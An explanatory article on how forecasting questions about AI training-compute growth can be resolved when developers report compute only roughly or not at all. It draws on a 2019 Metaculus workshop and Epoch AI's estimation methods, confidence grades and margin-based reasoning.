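# Resolving forecasts about AI training compute when the figures are approximate or missing

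## What compute-trend questions ask, and why the figure is often missing

Forecasting platforms post questions about future events, collect probabilities from forecasters and score them once the outcome is known. Some of these questions are about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, and how fast the largest such number grows. A resolver, which can be a person, panel or platform, makes the official decision on how each question came out (the resolution) under written rules (the resolution criteria). On compute questions, the resolver depends on what developers publish. Many publish no figure, and others publish one that is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

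A group of forecasters ran into this difficulty in 2019, in an online workshop on questions from the AI section of Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Remote group sessions for members of that section had begun that February, according to Metaculus' *Weekly forecasting sessions* (2019). The announcement *AI Forecasting online workshop* describes the format the organisers were trying. Participants meet online for an hour and a half and spend much of it working silently in a shared document, where they look for precedents, split a question into sub-questions and express their uncertainty as probabilities. The group went through what was unclear about resolution before anyone gave a probability.

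One participant asked how a question should resolve if, in a two-year period, experiment A uses 1 unit of compute, experiment B uses 1.01, and experiment C looks as if it might have used 1,000, but its authors don't give an exact figure. The group wrote down three possibilities. Sometimes an order-of-magnitude estimate, which may be off by about a factor of ten either way, is enough. Sometimes the question might resolve as ambiguous, which on most platforms means it closes with no answer and no scores. In other cases, everyone has to wait until somebody releases enough information for an estimate.

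That answer is sensible, but it leaves unclear when each course applies. The workshop tested for badly worded questions by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the future and checking whether she would have to ask what the question meant. The question about Experiment C passes easily, because she could look up how many operations C used and resolve it. A human resolver would still be stuck, however clear the criteria, because better wording can't supply the missing evidence.

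### The three growth questions

The workshop worked on three versions of one question: by 2024, will there have been a two-year interval in which the AI-compute trend grew by less than a factor of 2, 8 or 32? The "trend" here is the growth of the compute record, which is the largest training compute of any system announced up to a given date.

The wording is easy to read backwards because "yes" means that growth fell short. Each question resolves yes if the record grows by less than the threshold in any two-year interval up to the deadline, and otherwise no. If the record does not double in an interval, it also does not grow 8x or 32x, so a forecaster's probability of yes must not fall as the threshold rises. One participant's first forecasts for the three thresholds were 20%, 60% and 85%, and another's final forecasts were 14%, 40% and 80%.

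Those numbers look pessimistic against the trend as people understood it then. The trend comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes its main result, that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000x in total, but notes that AI Impacts had not verified the calculations. At that pace the record grows about 116-fold in two years, far above the highest threshold. Steady growth of 32x in two years needs a doubling every 4.8 months, 8x needs one every 8 months, and 2x needs one every 24 months. Moore's law, with the 18-month doubling that OpenAI used for comparison, would give about 2.5x.

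Participants were pessimistic partly because they expected a continuing trend to push the cost of a single experiment into the billions of dollars within a few years. Another reason was that the compute record moves in jumps. One participant read OpenAI's chart as showing a new record about once a year. If one developer sets a record and the next comes 25 months later at 40 times the size, a two-year interval between them contains no growth, and all three questions resolve yes even though compute is growing rapidly over the longer run.

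A participant checked this against the five overlapping two-year periods between 2012 and 2018. The maximum at least doubled in four of them and grew tenfold in three. The participant found it hard to tell whether it grew 32x in one period or two. OpenAI drew its trend from these years, but even with the chart available, the figures were too coarse to settle the count.

If the resolver leaves C out because its figure is missing, growth looks too small over an interval that ends with C, and too large over a later interval that begins while C is the true record.

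### Units and counting rules

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, in practice one addition or one multiplication. Training runs involve so many that forecasters in 2019 preferred a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day: a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Training OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, took 800 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI systems, rounds a petaflop/s-day up to 10^20 FLOP. The rounding adds about 16%, which hardly matters when the estimate itself may be off by a factor of ten.

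Some researchers count "multiply-adds", each a multiplication and an addition together, and some software that measures operations counts such a pair as one FLOP. Epoch AI counts it as two. The two counts differ by a factor of two, which equals the lowest growth threshold. A resolver who compares one system's multiply-adds with another system's FLOP can therefore find a doubling that never happened or miss a real one.

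Some errors are more careless. Workshop participants listed AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, at 10 to 25 petaflop/s-days, but elsewhere quoted an estimate of 28,000 petaflop/s-days. The list's figures were almost certainly in thousands, but weren't labeled that way.

Another Metaculus question, *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), set a fixed threshold of about 6.02 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 7,000 petaflop/s-days, to be reached by the end of 2019. If the estimate of 28,000 petaflop/s-days for AlphaStar was right, a system had already used four times that amount. The community gave the event a 70% chance, but the question resolved no on 1 February 2020. We can't tell from the outcome alone whether the estimate was too high or the resolver did not accept an estimate of that kind.

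For the growth questions, the workshop settled most of the counting rules before the forecasting began:

- The measure is the number of operations. Money spent doesn't count, and neither does price-performance (operations per dollar).
- The count covers training for one particular system. A participant had asked whether "one experiment" might mean a whole project, such as the effort to master Go. It does not.
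- Architecture search (automated trials of many network designs) and hyperparameter tuning (trial runs to choose the training settings) stay out.
- Numerical precision makes no difference. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.
- The date is that of the first public announcement, rather than the day the training ended or the day a journal or conference accepted the paper.

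Each rule has a drawback. The rule on precision, for example, counts operations equally whatever the number format, but chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. A developer who switches to a coarser format therefore raises the count without buying any hardware. One participant thought that a gradual move to fewer bits, perhaps one bit a year, could keep the trend going for five years. The record would then rise partly because each operation needed less hardware.

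The dating rule settles which interval a long training run belongs to. OpenAI Five trained for about ten months, and a two-year interval could easily begin or end during such a run. The rule goes by when the system was announced, so a jump announced in March belongs to March even if the developer releases the compute figure the following year or never. Another participant wrote that developers reveal most experiments only one to three years later, a lag that can move a record from one two-year interval to the next.

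### How often the figure is missing

According to its caption, which AI Impacts reproduces, OpenAI's chart includes only fairly prominent results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. Its highest point at any date is therefore the largest run that outsiders could estimate, and the true record may be higher if a developer didn't publish those details.

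*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,058 research papers on tasks such as image classification and translation to find out how far progress in AI depended on computing power. The researchers read the papers by hand, looking for operation counts, chip types, numbers of chips and running times. Many papers gave no computational details and others gave only a few, even though large machine-learning conferences had introduced reproducibility checklists.

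The team therefore kept two tallies. One covers models with a known number of operations for a single pass through the network. The other covers models with a known "hardware burden", which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the running time. The team counted models rather than papers because one paper may describe several models.

| Benchmark and task | Models | Operations per pass known | Hardware burden known |
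| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, image classification | 166 | 62 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, image classification | 91 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 66 | 3 | 0 |
| MS COCO, object detection | 95 | 27 | 33 |
| SQuAD 1.1, question answering | 60 | 3 | 16 |
| CoNLL 2003, named-entity recognition | 40 | 5 | 13 |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 33 | 9 | 13 |
| WMT 2014, English to German | 42 | 4 | 13 |
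| SWB Hub 500, speech recognition | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The last column is the relevant one for resolving a compute question. A resolver can learn little about training compute from operations per pass without also knowing how many passes the training took. Hardware burden measures the whole run, though Thompson and colleagues call it less precise because it depends on how efficiently the software used the chips. On every benchmark, it is available for fewer than two in five models. On ImageNet, which has the longest history and the most data, it is available for about one in four.

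Those papers are now at least six years old, and reporting has improved since. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 13,921 papers from the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on natural language processing, between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to extract every mention of the GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) that the papers' own experiments ran on. The extraction scored 0.879 out of 1 when checked against human annotations of 400 papers, with an answer counted as correct only if both the chip model and the number of chips were right.

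Over the whole period, 49.6% of the papers named an identifiable GPU model, and 38.5% gave both the model and the number of chips. The share that gave both rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

These details don't establish training compute, because eight chips can run for an hour or for three months. Chen and colleagues sampled 240 papers that reported GPUs, 15 from each combination of conference and year, and looked for any indication of how much computing was used, such as running time, the number of runs or the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed. Of the 240 papers, 92 (38.3%) gave at least one such indication. Those papers used different measures, some giving hours and others the number of runs, so the team gave up on calculating even GPU-hours across the collection.

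Multiplying the two shares suggests that roughly one paper in five names its chips and also gives some indication of how much they ran. The estimate is rough because the audit sampled each conference and year equally, regardless of size. It may also be a little low, because the auditors read the passages about GPUs that the software had extracted and could have missed a running time given elsewhere in the paper. Some papers omit these details because there is little to report. Some NLP researchers, for example, train no models and send their queries to a commercial model over the internet, so the heavy computing happens on someone else's machines.

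A larger problem with both studies is that their samples consist mostly of ordinary research, while a compute-trend question depends on the one or two largest systems of a period. Chen and colleagues found no clear sign that papers with industry authors disclosed their hardware less often than others. The estimated difference in naming a GPU model was under one percentage point, with an interval of roughly four points either side. But their collection excludes companies' technical reports, where a record run would often appear. Workshop participants had a similar worry about governments, which they counted among the few bodies able to spend more than $20 million on a single experiment. They wondered whether any US agency would publish the results.

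### No figure, a vague figure, and ingredients

"The authors do not say" covers situations that call for different treatment, and a resolver should find out early which one applies.

Sometimes there is no information from which to estimate compute. A paper that mentions only "GPU servers", one of the boundary cases in the annotation guide of Chen and colleagues, gives neither the type nor the number of chips, so the hardware could be anything from a single machine to a large cluster. The extreme case is a run that a government or company has not announced at all. Under the workshop's dating rule, such a run does not yet count for the question.

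In other cases a figure is available but vague, as with Experiment C and, in 2019, AlphaStar. Participants had no exact number for AlphaStar's training compute, and Metaculus ran a separate forecasting question on it, as it did for OpenAI's language model GPT-2. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used 1.8 in the same units as the workshop's range of 10 to 25, which implies growth of between 5.6x and 14x. Compute had clearly more than doubled and grown by less than 32x, but the range is too wide to show whether it had reached the 8x threshold.

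A figure can also look exact but measure the wrong thing. Thompson and colleagues cite more than 2 million GPU-hours for the Evolved Transformer, a translation system designed through an automated architecture search. That total comes from the search, which the workshop's rules exclude.

The most hopeful case is a paper that omits the compute figure but gives enough detail to estimate it. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, staff do this routinely. They enter a published figure where there is one, and otherwise estimate it from the hardware and running time or from the structure of the model and its data. OpenAI did much the same for its trend in 2018. NoisyStudent, an image classifier from 2019, trained on about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for six days, and AlexNet, the 2012 system at the start of OpenAI's trend, trained on two GPUs for five to six days.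 Chip counts and training times like these provide most of the information needed for an estimate.

A missing figure is less of a problem when another source has it. When a paper named a chip but not its speed, Thompson and colleagues looked the speed up in the manufacturer's specifications or a public database. The training time is harder to recover because usually only the people who ran the training know it. If a paper reports "eight A100 GPUs" with no duration, the training could have taken a day or a month, a 30-fold difference in compute that is nearly as large as the 32x threshold.

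## Estimating training compute from what a paper does disclose

Epoch AI has three methods for estimating training compute when a paper doesn't report it. Operation counting uses the size of the network and the amount of training data. The hardware method is based on which chips were used and how long they ran. When a developer discloses almost nothing, benchmark inference estimates compute from the model's test scores.

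Epoch AI counts operations whenever it can, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about how efficiently the chips ran. Often, though, the choice depends on what the developer has published. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields in its database, lists how many of 3,731 models have an entry for each ingredient:

| Ingredient | Method that uses it | Models with an entry | Share |
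| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (size of the network) | Operation counting | 2,377 | 64% |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | Operation counting | 809 | 22% |
| Type of chip | Hardware | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | Hardware | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | Hardware | 558 | 15% |
| Utilization (share of peak speed) | Hardware | 63 | 2% |

Some training times may be missing from Epoch AI's database because its staff didn't fill in the field, not because the developer didn't disclose them. Still, the database has a compute figure for 1,429 models (38%), more than twice as many as have a training time. For many of those models, somebody must have got the compute figure without using a training time.

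### Counting operations

For an ordinary ("dense") transformer, the network design behind most language models, the estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs.

Parameters are the numbers that a network learns. In a language model, each training example is one token. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training example. In a simple layer, each parameter is the weight on one connection between two artificial neurons. As an example passes forward through the network, the chip multiplies a number by that weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The chip then works back through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. According to Epoch AI's earlier guide, this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the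 forward pass, or about four per parameter. Each layer needs one calculation of how the error depends on its weights and another of how the error depends on its inputs, and each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

Updating the weights also takes operations. Developers usually process a large batch of examples before each update, so this adds a negligible number of operations per example. With small batches, it adds enough to raise the factor of 6 towards 8.

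Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is an easy case. It has 70 billion parameters and trained for one epoch on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The shortcut assumes that the forward pass uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition per example, but some parameters are used in neither. A language model begins with an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Epoch AI works through the original transformer, the translation system from the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, layer by layer and finds that one token's forward pass takes 3.1 × 10^8 operations. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 × 10^9 tokens. Multiplying the operations per token by the number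 of tokens, then by three to include the backward pass, gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, with the paper's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more. Nearly all of the difference comes from 62 million embedding parameters. The error is smaller in large models, because widening a network enlarges its other layers faster than its embedding tables.

Other parameters are used many times per example. A convolutional network, the usual design for image recognition in the 2010s, applies the same small filter across the whole image, so it has far more connections than parameters. Epoch AI's more general rule is therefore two operations per connection. Recurrent networks, an older design for text and speech, apply the same weights to every item in a sequence, so the resolver has to multiply by the average sequence length.

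Epoch AI itself has made an error with convolutional layers. The table in its earlier guide gives the forward operations of a convolutional layer as 2 × K² × C × H × W × D / S². Here K is the width of the filter, C the number of input channels, H and W the height and width of the image, D the number of filters and S the step by which the filter moves. The current documentation replaces K² × H × W with H² × W², which is right only if the filter is as large as the image. A worked example in the guide also uses the faulty version, giving 1.0 × 10^12 operations per image for a layer with 16 filters, each 5 pixels wide, on images 400 pixels square. The formula in the guide's own table gives 1.6 × 10^8, which is 6,400 times less. Correcting the error reduces the example's training compute from 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^16.

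Few recent compute records belong to convolutional networks, so this mistake is unlikely to change how a question resolves. But it shows that a precise-looking count can be wrong by more than any missing input would explain, so a second estimate by another method is worthwhile.

A mixture-of-experts model needs a different adjustment because it sends each token through only a few of its many alternative blocks, called experts. The resolver should count only the connections in the active experts. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses a tenth of them on each token, the full parameter count overstates its compute tenfold. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is apparently a mixture-of-experts model. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reported that it had more than a trillion parameters but did not use all of them on every token. For a given amount of data, the total parameter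 count alone gives only an upper limit on compute.

The amount of training data can also be hard to determine. A paper may describe a dataset without stating how many times the model went through it, and four passes take four times as much compute as one. Some papers instead give the number of training steps and the batch size, which work just as well because their product is the number of examples processed.

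Researchers who have the code can also run a profiler, a program that counts operations as the model executes. Epoch AI tried several and found none that measured training satisfactorily. The profilers counted operations adequately in the forward pass, but most gave wrong counts once the backward pass was included, and some left out operations that their developers had not added support for.

### Working from the hardware

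If the network is too complex to count, or its size is secret, the chips may be enough:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that the training run achieves.

Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, a 2020 model from OpenAI that generates images. OpenAI wrote that the large version trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being a chip made by NVIDIA. That one figure covers both the number of chips and the time, because 250 chips running for ten days do as much work as 2,500 running for one. The V100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 125 × 10^12 operations a second, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization:

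2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute using the number of V100-days from OpenAI and the V100's speed from NVIDIA. It guessed the utilization and also guessed that training used 16-bit numbers.

A resolver can guess utilization fairly safely. Chips run below their peak speed because memory supplies data more slowly than they can process it and because they have to exchange results over a network. Utilization is typically 30 to 50% for large runs across many chips. If the true value is in that range, assuming 40% will make the compute estimate at most a third too high or a fifth too low.

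Some hardware utilization rates fall outside the usual range. According to figures that Epoch AI collected, GPT-3 trained at about 25% utilization and Google's LaMDA at 56.5%, more than twice as high. Epoch AI's own experiments on single chips ranged from 30% to 75%. One forecaster assumed only 10% for developers who don't try hard to make their code efficient. The usual range therefore suits a big company's main model better than it suits an academic's side project.

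A published utilization figure may be one of two kinds. Model FLOP utilization counts only the operations that contribute to the finished model, while hardware FLOP utilization counts everything the chips computed, including work that never affects the model. Using the hardware figure in the formula can therefore make the estimate of training compute too high. Epoch AI prefers model FLOP utilization and has it for 63 models, compared with 25 for hardware FLOP utilization.

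The V100 chip's peak speed depends on how many bits are used for each number, so a compute estimate depends on that too. The paper on MedBERT, a medical model, reports one week of training on one V100, but it does not report the precision of the arithmetic or whether the training used the chip's tensor cores, circuits that speed up the main calculations. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of 4. At a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 operations a second and 30% utilization, a week comes to 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. At a quarter of that peak speed and the same utilization, it comes to 5.7 × 10^18.

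A paper's date and institution help in guessing which number format a training run used. Before 2019 most researchers used 32-bit numbers. Since mid-2020 the training software PyTorch has switched to 16-bit automatically on chips that support it. Big companies have engineers to make expensive runs efficient, which is why Epoch AI assumed 16-bit for ImageGPT. The format is harder to guess for academics. Most of the doctoral students Epoch AI asked hadn't tried to optimise their training runs.

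Sometimes the type of chip is missing as well. Google usually trains on its own TPUs, so the developer's name may be enough to identify it. Otherwise, Epoch AI's guide suggests using the average speed of the chips in papers from the same year, and supplies averages from 35 publications. These averages are crude. The 32-bit average rises sevenfold between 2018 and 2019, so the estimate for a 2019 paper that used 2018 hardware could be seven times too high. For 2020, the 16-bit average is also seven times the 32-bit one, so a resolver who has to guess the number format as well as the chip could introduce a second large error.

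Some mistakes come from misreading a disclosed figure. Meta reported 3.3 million GPU-hours for Llama 2, but that total covers every size of the model, and the 70-billion-parameter version took 1,720,320 of them. Using the total for the largest version would nearly double its estimated compute, enough to produce a false "no" on the workshop's lowest growth threshold. The specification sheet for NVIDIA's A100, a later chip, can also be misread, because some of the speeds it lists assume that the chip can skip part of the arithmetic, a technique relevant only to running a finished model.

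With the right number of GPU-hours and an assumed utilization of 40%, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 2-70B. Operation counting gave 8.4 × 10^23, which is 9% higher. The two estimates would match if utilization had been about 43%, which is plausible. This check is useful whenever a paper discloses enough for both methods. If the implied utilization were 5% or 120%, the resolver would know that one of the inputs was wrong.

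GPT-4 is a much harder case because OpenAI did not publish the hardware or the duration. Epoch AI estimates both from secondhand reports. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, takes the duration to be 90 to 100 days. Suppose 25,000 A100s, each with a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 operations a second, ran at 40% utilization for 95 days. The training compute would be 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. With 15,000 chips it would be 1.5 × 10^25, and with 25,000 chips running for 150 days it would be 4.0 × 10^25. None of these totals looks absurd, and the published reports are the only evidence for choosing between them.

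Even with satellite images, chip count and training time remain uncertain. For one undisclosed OpenAI run, Epoch AI's 10th-to-90th percentile ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (the generation after the A100) and 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low figures gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the two high ones gives 16.5 million, 4.6 times as many. But both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 10th-to-90th percentile range for chip-days narrows to about a factor of 3. Utilization and number format add further uncertainty.

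Developers sometimes reveal what a run cost. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, but Epoch AI's prices for that OpenAI run ranged from $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, which adds another factor of two to the uncertainty.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

If a developer discloses neither the network nor the chips, outsiders can still test the model. More compute generally brings higher scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, so a score is some evidence of the compute behind it. Epoch AI's procedure runs as follows:

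1. Collect models with known training compute, along with their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the compute.
3. Read the curve in reverse, to find the compute at which a typical model would reach the unknown model's score.
4. Hide some of the scores and check that the estimates stay reasonable without them.
5. Combine the result with anything known about the developer's computing resources.

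The method works best when the models with known training compute resemble the model being estimated. When Epoch AI used the method on the leading language models of 2024, it compared them only with models that used compute at least about as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family. Including older and less efficient models would have made the estimates too high, since those models needed more compute to reach the same score.

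Epoch AI used this method to estimate the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and labeled the estimate low-precision. The same list includes a low-precision estimate for Aramco Metabrain AI based on parameter count and dataset size, so operation counting doesn't guarantee precision either.

The S-shaped curve relating benchmark score to training compute is nearly flat at both ends, so scores there give very little information about compute. On the simplest such curve, the logistic, a rise from 94% to 99% takes about nine times as many orders of magnitude of compute as a rise from 50% to 55%. A model that answers nearly every question correctly could have been trained with almost any large amount of compute. Leading models now reach the top of many benchmarks within a year or two, so a resolver needs harder benchmarks on which scores can still rise.

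New training techniques are a bigger problem, because they raise scores without much compute. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model with extra training in working through problems step by step. In a joint article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compared o1 at its strongest setting with GPT-4o, which they thought was probably its base model. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though o1 also uses more compute on each answer. Estimating o1's training compute from a curve fitted to models that predate this technique would therefore give a figure that is far too high.

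Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", can also make compute estimates based on a model's scores too high. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. Estimating its compute from its scores, using a curve through models like the teacher, might give a figure about 30 times too high.

Epoch AI also warns users to exclude these estimates from any study of how scores depend on compute. Suppose a researcher fits a curve to 20 models with known compute, uses it to estimate compute for 20 more, and then plots all 40. The added points fall close to the curve because the curve produced them. The relationship will look twice as well supported as it is, and an unusually efficient model will look ordinary. Users can filter these entries out using the database's field for estimation method.

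A benchmark-based estimate is legitimate, if weak, evidence for a question about the size of the compute record, but it would be circular for a question about how much compute a given level of performance takes.

### Confidence grades and the factor-of-two claim

Errors in the ingredients multiply, so it makes sense to express the uncertainty of an estimate as a factor. Epoch AI gives each record one of three confidence grades, each with a 90% interval:

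| Grade | 90% interval | Interval around 10^24 FLOP | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Within 3x | 3.3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 | A reported figure, or an estimate in which utilization is the only guess |
| Likely | Within 10x | 10^23 to 10^25 | A further ambiguity, such as MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | Within 31x | 3.2 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^25 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and duration, as with GPT-4 |

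The factor applies in both directions, so the top of a Confident interval is nine times the bottom, and the top of a Speculative one is nearly a thousand times the bottom. If the grades are accurate, the true value falls outside the interval for about one estimate in ten.

Epoch AI assigns a grade based on which parts of the estimate are uncertain and by how much. A record is Confident if the developer reports everything directly, or if staff can calculate the figure without assuming anything, for example because the paper gives the chip type, number of chips, training time, number format and utilization. An assumed utilization alone doesn't lower the grade, since the usual range of 30 to 50% is much narrower than the limit of a factor of 3. MedBERT's factor of 4 is just over that limit. Speculative estimates usually come from partial hardware information, benchmark scores or leaks. Others,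 according to Epoch AI, come from statements such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, which fit a wide range of values.

Epoch AI explains that each grade describes the most uncertain of three entries in a record: training compute, number of parameters and dataset size. Compute is usually the most uncertain, but a model with a well-documented compute figure can still get a low grade because its dataset size is unknown. The record's notes explain where each figure came from and are more informative than the grade alone. Older copies of the database need extra care because Epoch AI only defined the grades as 90% intervals in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*.

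These intervals look pessimistic compared with an earlier claim by some of the same researchers. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two. To allow for errors of this size when they calculated the uncertainty of their trends, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two. Their dataset of 123 notable systems grew into Epoch AI's database.

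The evidence for the factor of two comes from a few models whose training compute the researchers could estimate both by counting operations and from the hardware. The two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7, which is some reason to trust the methods. But it is much weaker evidence about estimates for a model whose developer has disclosed nothing, because the comparison includes only unusually well-documented models, whose developers published enough to use both methods. It therefore leaves out the errors that come from guessing a cluster's size or a run's duration.

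Operation counting and the hardware method can also agree and both be wrong, because both can miss a stage of training that the paper leaves out. Part of the gap between the 2022 claim and the Confident grade is a matter of definition, since saying that "most" estimates are within a factor of two is a weaker claim than saying that 90% are.

Sevilla and colleagues drew their sample mainly from academic publications, and they noted that less data was available on closed commercial systems and that some papers omitted the training time. These gaps mattered less for their purpose, which was to fit a trend through more than a hundred systems over seven decades. Compute grew by about twenty orders of magnitude in that time, and independent errors in single points largely cancel out over such a span. A resolver judges only one or two systems, so the errors don't cancel. Questions about the compute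 record also depend on the largest recent models, whose developers often disclose the least. For GPT-4, the uncertainty starts at a factor of 31, which better evidence about the hardware or duration may narrow.

### What counts as training since reasoning models appeared

All three methods require agreement on what counts as training compute, and for most of the past decade nearly everyone agreed. A developer trained a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text (pre-training), then used a little more compute to refine its behaviour (post-training). According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Leaving out post-training therefore lowered the total by about 1%, far less than the likely error in any guess about utilization.

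Reasoning models devote a larger share of their training compute to post-training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from a score for each attempt. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as its base model had used for pre-training. At that time, the compute used in reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If post-training starts at a hundredth of pre-training and both keep growing at those rates, they are equal after about ten months, and counting only pre-training then misses half of the total. Epoch AI did not expect reasoning training to keep growing this fast for much longer than a year. Even so, a resolver can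 no longer assume that post-training is negligible or apply one fixed percentage to every model.

Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate than compute for pre-training. In pre-training, the number of tokens in the formula is the amount of text the model was trained on. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text itself, and each token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Training on that token takes roughly six more. The total depends on how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many it was trained on, and none of these can be worked out from the size of the problem set.

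The hardware method avoids the counting, but utilization is less certain for reinforcement learning because generating text one token at a time can leave a chip mostly idle. SemiAnalysis put utilization below 5% for a trillion-parameter model serving a single user on eight H100s. Training systems handle many attempts at once and should do much better than that, but there is no reason to expect the 30 to 50% typical of pre-training. Applying that range to a long reinforcement-learning run may well overestimate the number of operations.

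Another dispute is whether "training" includes the experiments that precede the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the run that produces the named model as the last step in a long process of experiments at various scales. The workshop's rules and Epoch AI both exclude those experiments. Including them can change which of two models took more compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run, but probably more if the experiments count.

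Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, raises a similar problem. Epoch AI says that using GPT-4o, a larger model, to generate data for the small language model phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, and calls this a relatively extreme case. The European Union's AI Act counts such generation towards training compute. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not, and neither does Epoch AI, which counts only pre-training and post-training. A model like phi-4 therefore has two defensible figures that differ by about a quarter.

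That is a small difference, smaller than a wrong guess about utilization. It becomes large if the compute used to train the larger model also counts, a question Epoch AI raises but does not settle. DistilBERT's own training took 3% of its teacher's compute, so including the teacher's training would make its figure about 34 times as large. That gap is wider than the Speculative grade allows for an estimate based on guesswork. The argument for including the teacher's compute is that the student could not have learned what it did without the teacher, so its own run understates what it took to produce. The argument against is that a teacher may have dozens of students and may also be a product itself, so counting its full training toward each student would count the same operations many times.

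Epoch AI's existing rule includes the original model's compute in the total when a developer trains a pretrained model further, but not when the developer uses that model to write training data for a new one. The two cases are similar in practice, and a developer might choose between them for reasons unrelated to compute.

The usual count also excludes reward models, which score the attempts in reinforcement learning, even though a developer may generate millions of responses to train one. It excludes models that filter or rewrite training data as well.

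Most of these items are too small to matter given the error in a rough estimate, but an unreleased teacher model may not be. Suppose a developer trains the largest model in history, never announces it, and uses it to write the training data for a smaller model that it releases. Epoch AI's rule excludes the teacher's training compute from the smaller model's total, and the workshop's rule counts only announced systems, so the teacher's training run would not change the compute record.

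## When a rough estimate settles a yes-or-no question

To resolve a yes-or-no question about compute, a resolver only needs to know which side of the threshold the true figure falls on. An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is good enough if it is a hundred times the threshold, but little better than a coin toss if it is close to the threshold. The resolver has to compare the likely error with the margin, which is the factor by which the estimate lies above or below the threshold.

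### The margin rule

Epoch AI's confidence grades correspond to 90% intervals of 3x either way for a Confident estimate, 10x for a Likely one and 31x for a Speculative one. If the true value is as likely to fall above the interval as below it, there is a 5% chance on each side.

Suppose a Likely estimate is exactly ten times the threshold. The bottom of its interval then equals the threshold, so a "yes" is wrong only if the true value lies below the interval, which has a 5% chance. If the true value lies above the interval, the answer is still yes. A larger margin makes an error less likely, and the same reasoning applies to an estimate below the threshold. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most 5% if the margin is at least 3 for a Confident estimate, 10 for a Likely one or 31 for a Speculative one.

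In the 2019 workshop's example, experiment B held the record at 1.01 units of compute until experiment C, which may have used 1,000. That would mean the record grew about 990-fold. Dividing this growth by each threshold gives a margin of 495 for 2x, 124 for 8x and 31 for 32x. Even a Speculative estimate of C shows that growth passed 2x and 8x in that interval. For 32x, the margin is at the limit of a Speculative estimate's error range, so a "yes" has about a 5% chance of being wrong.

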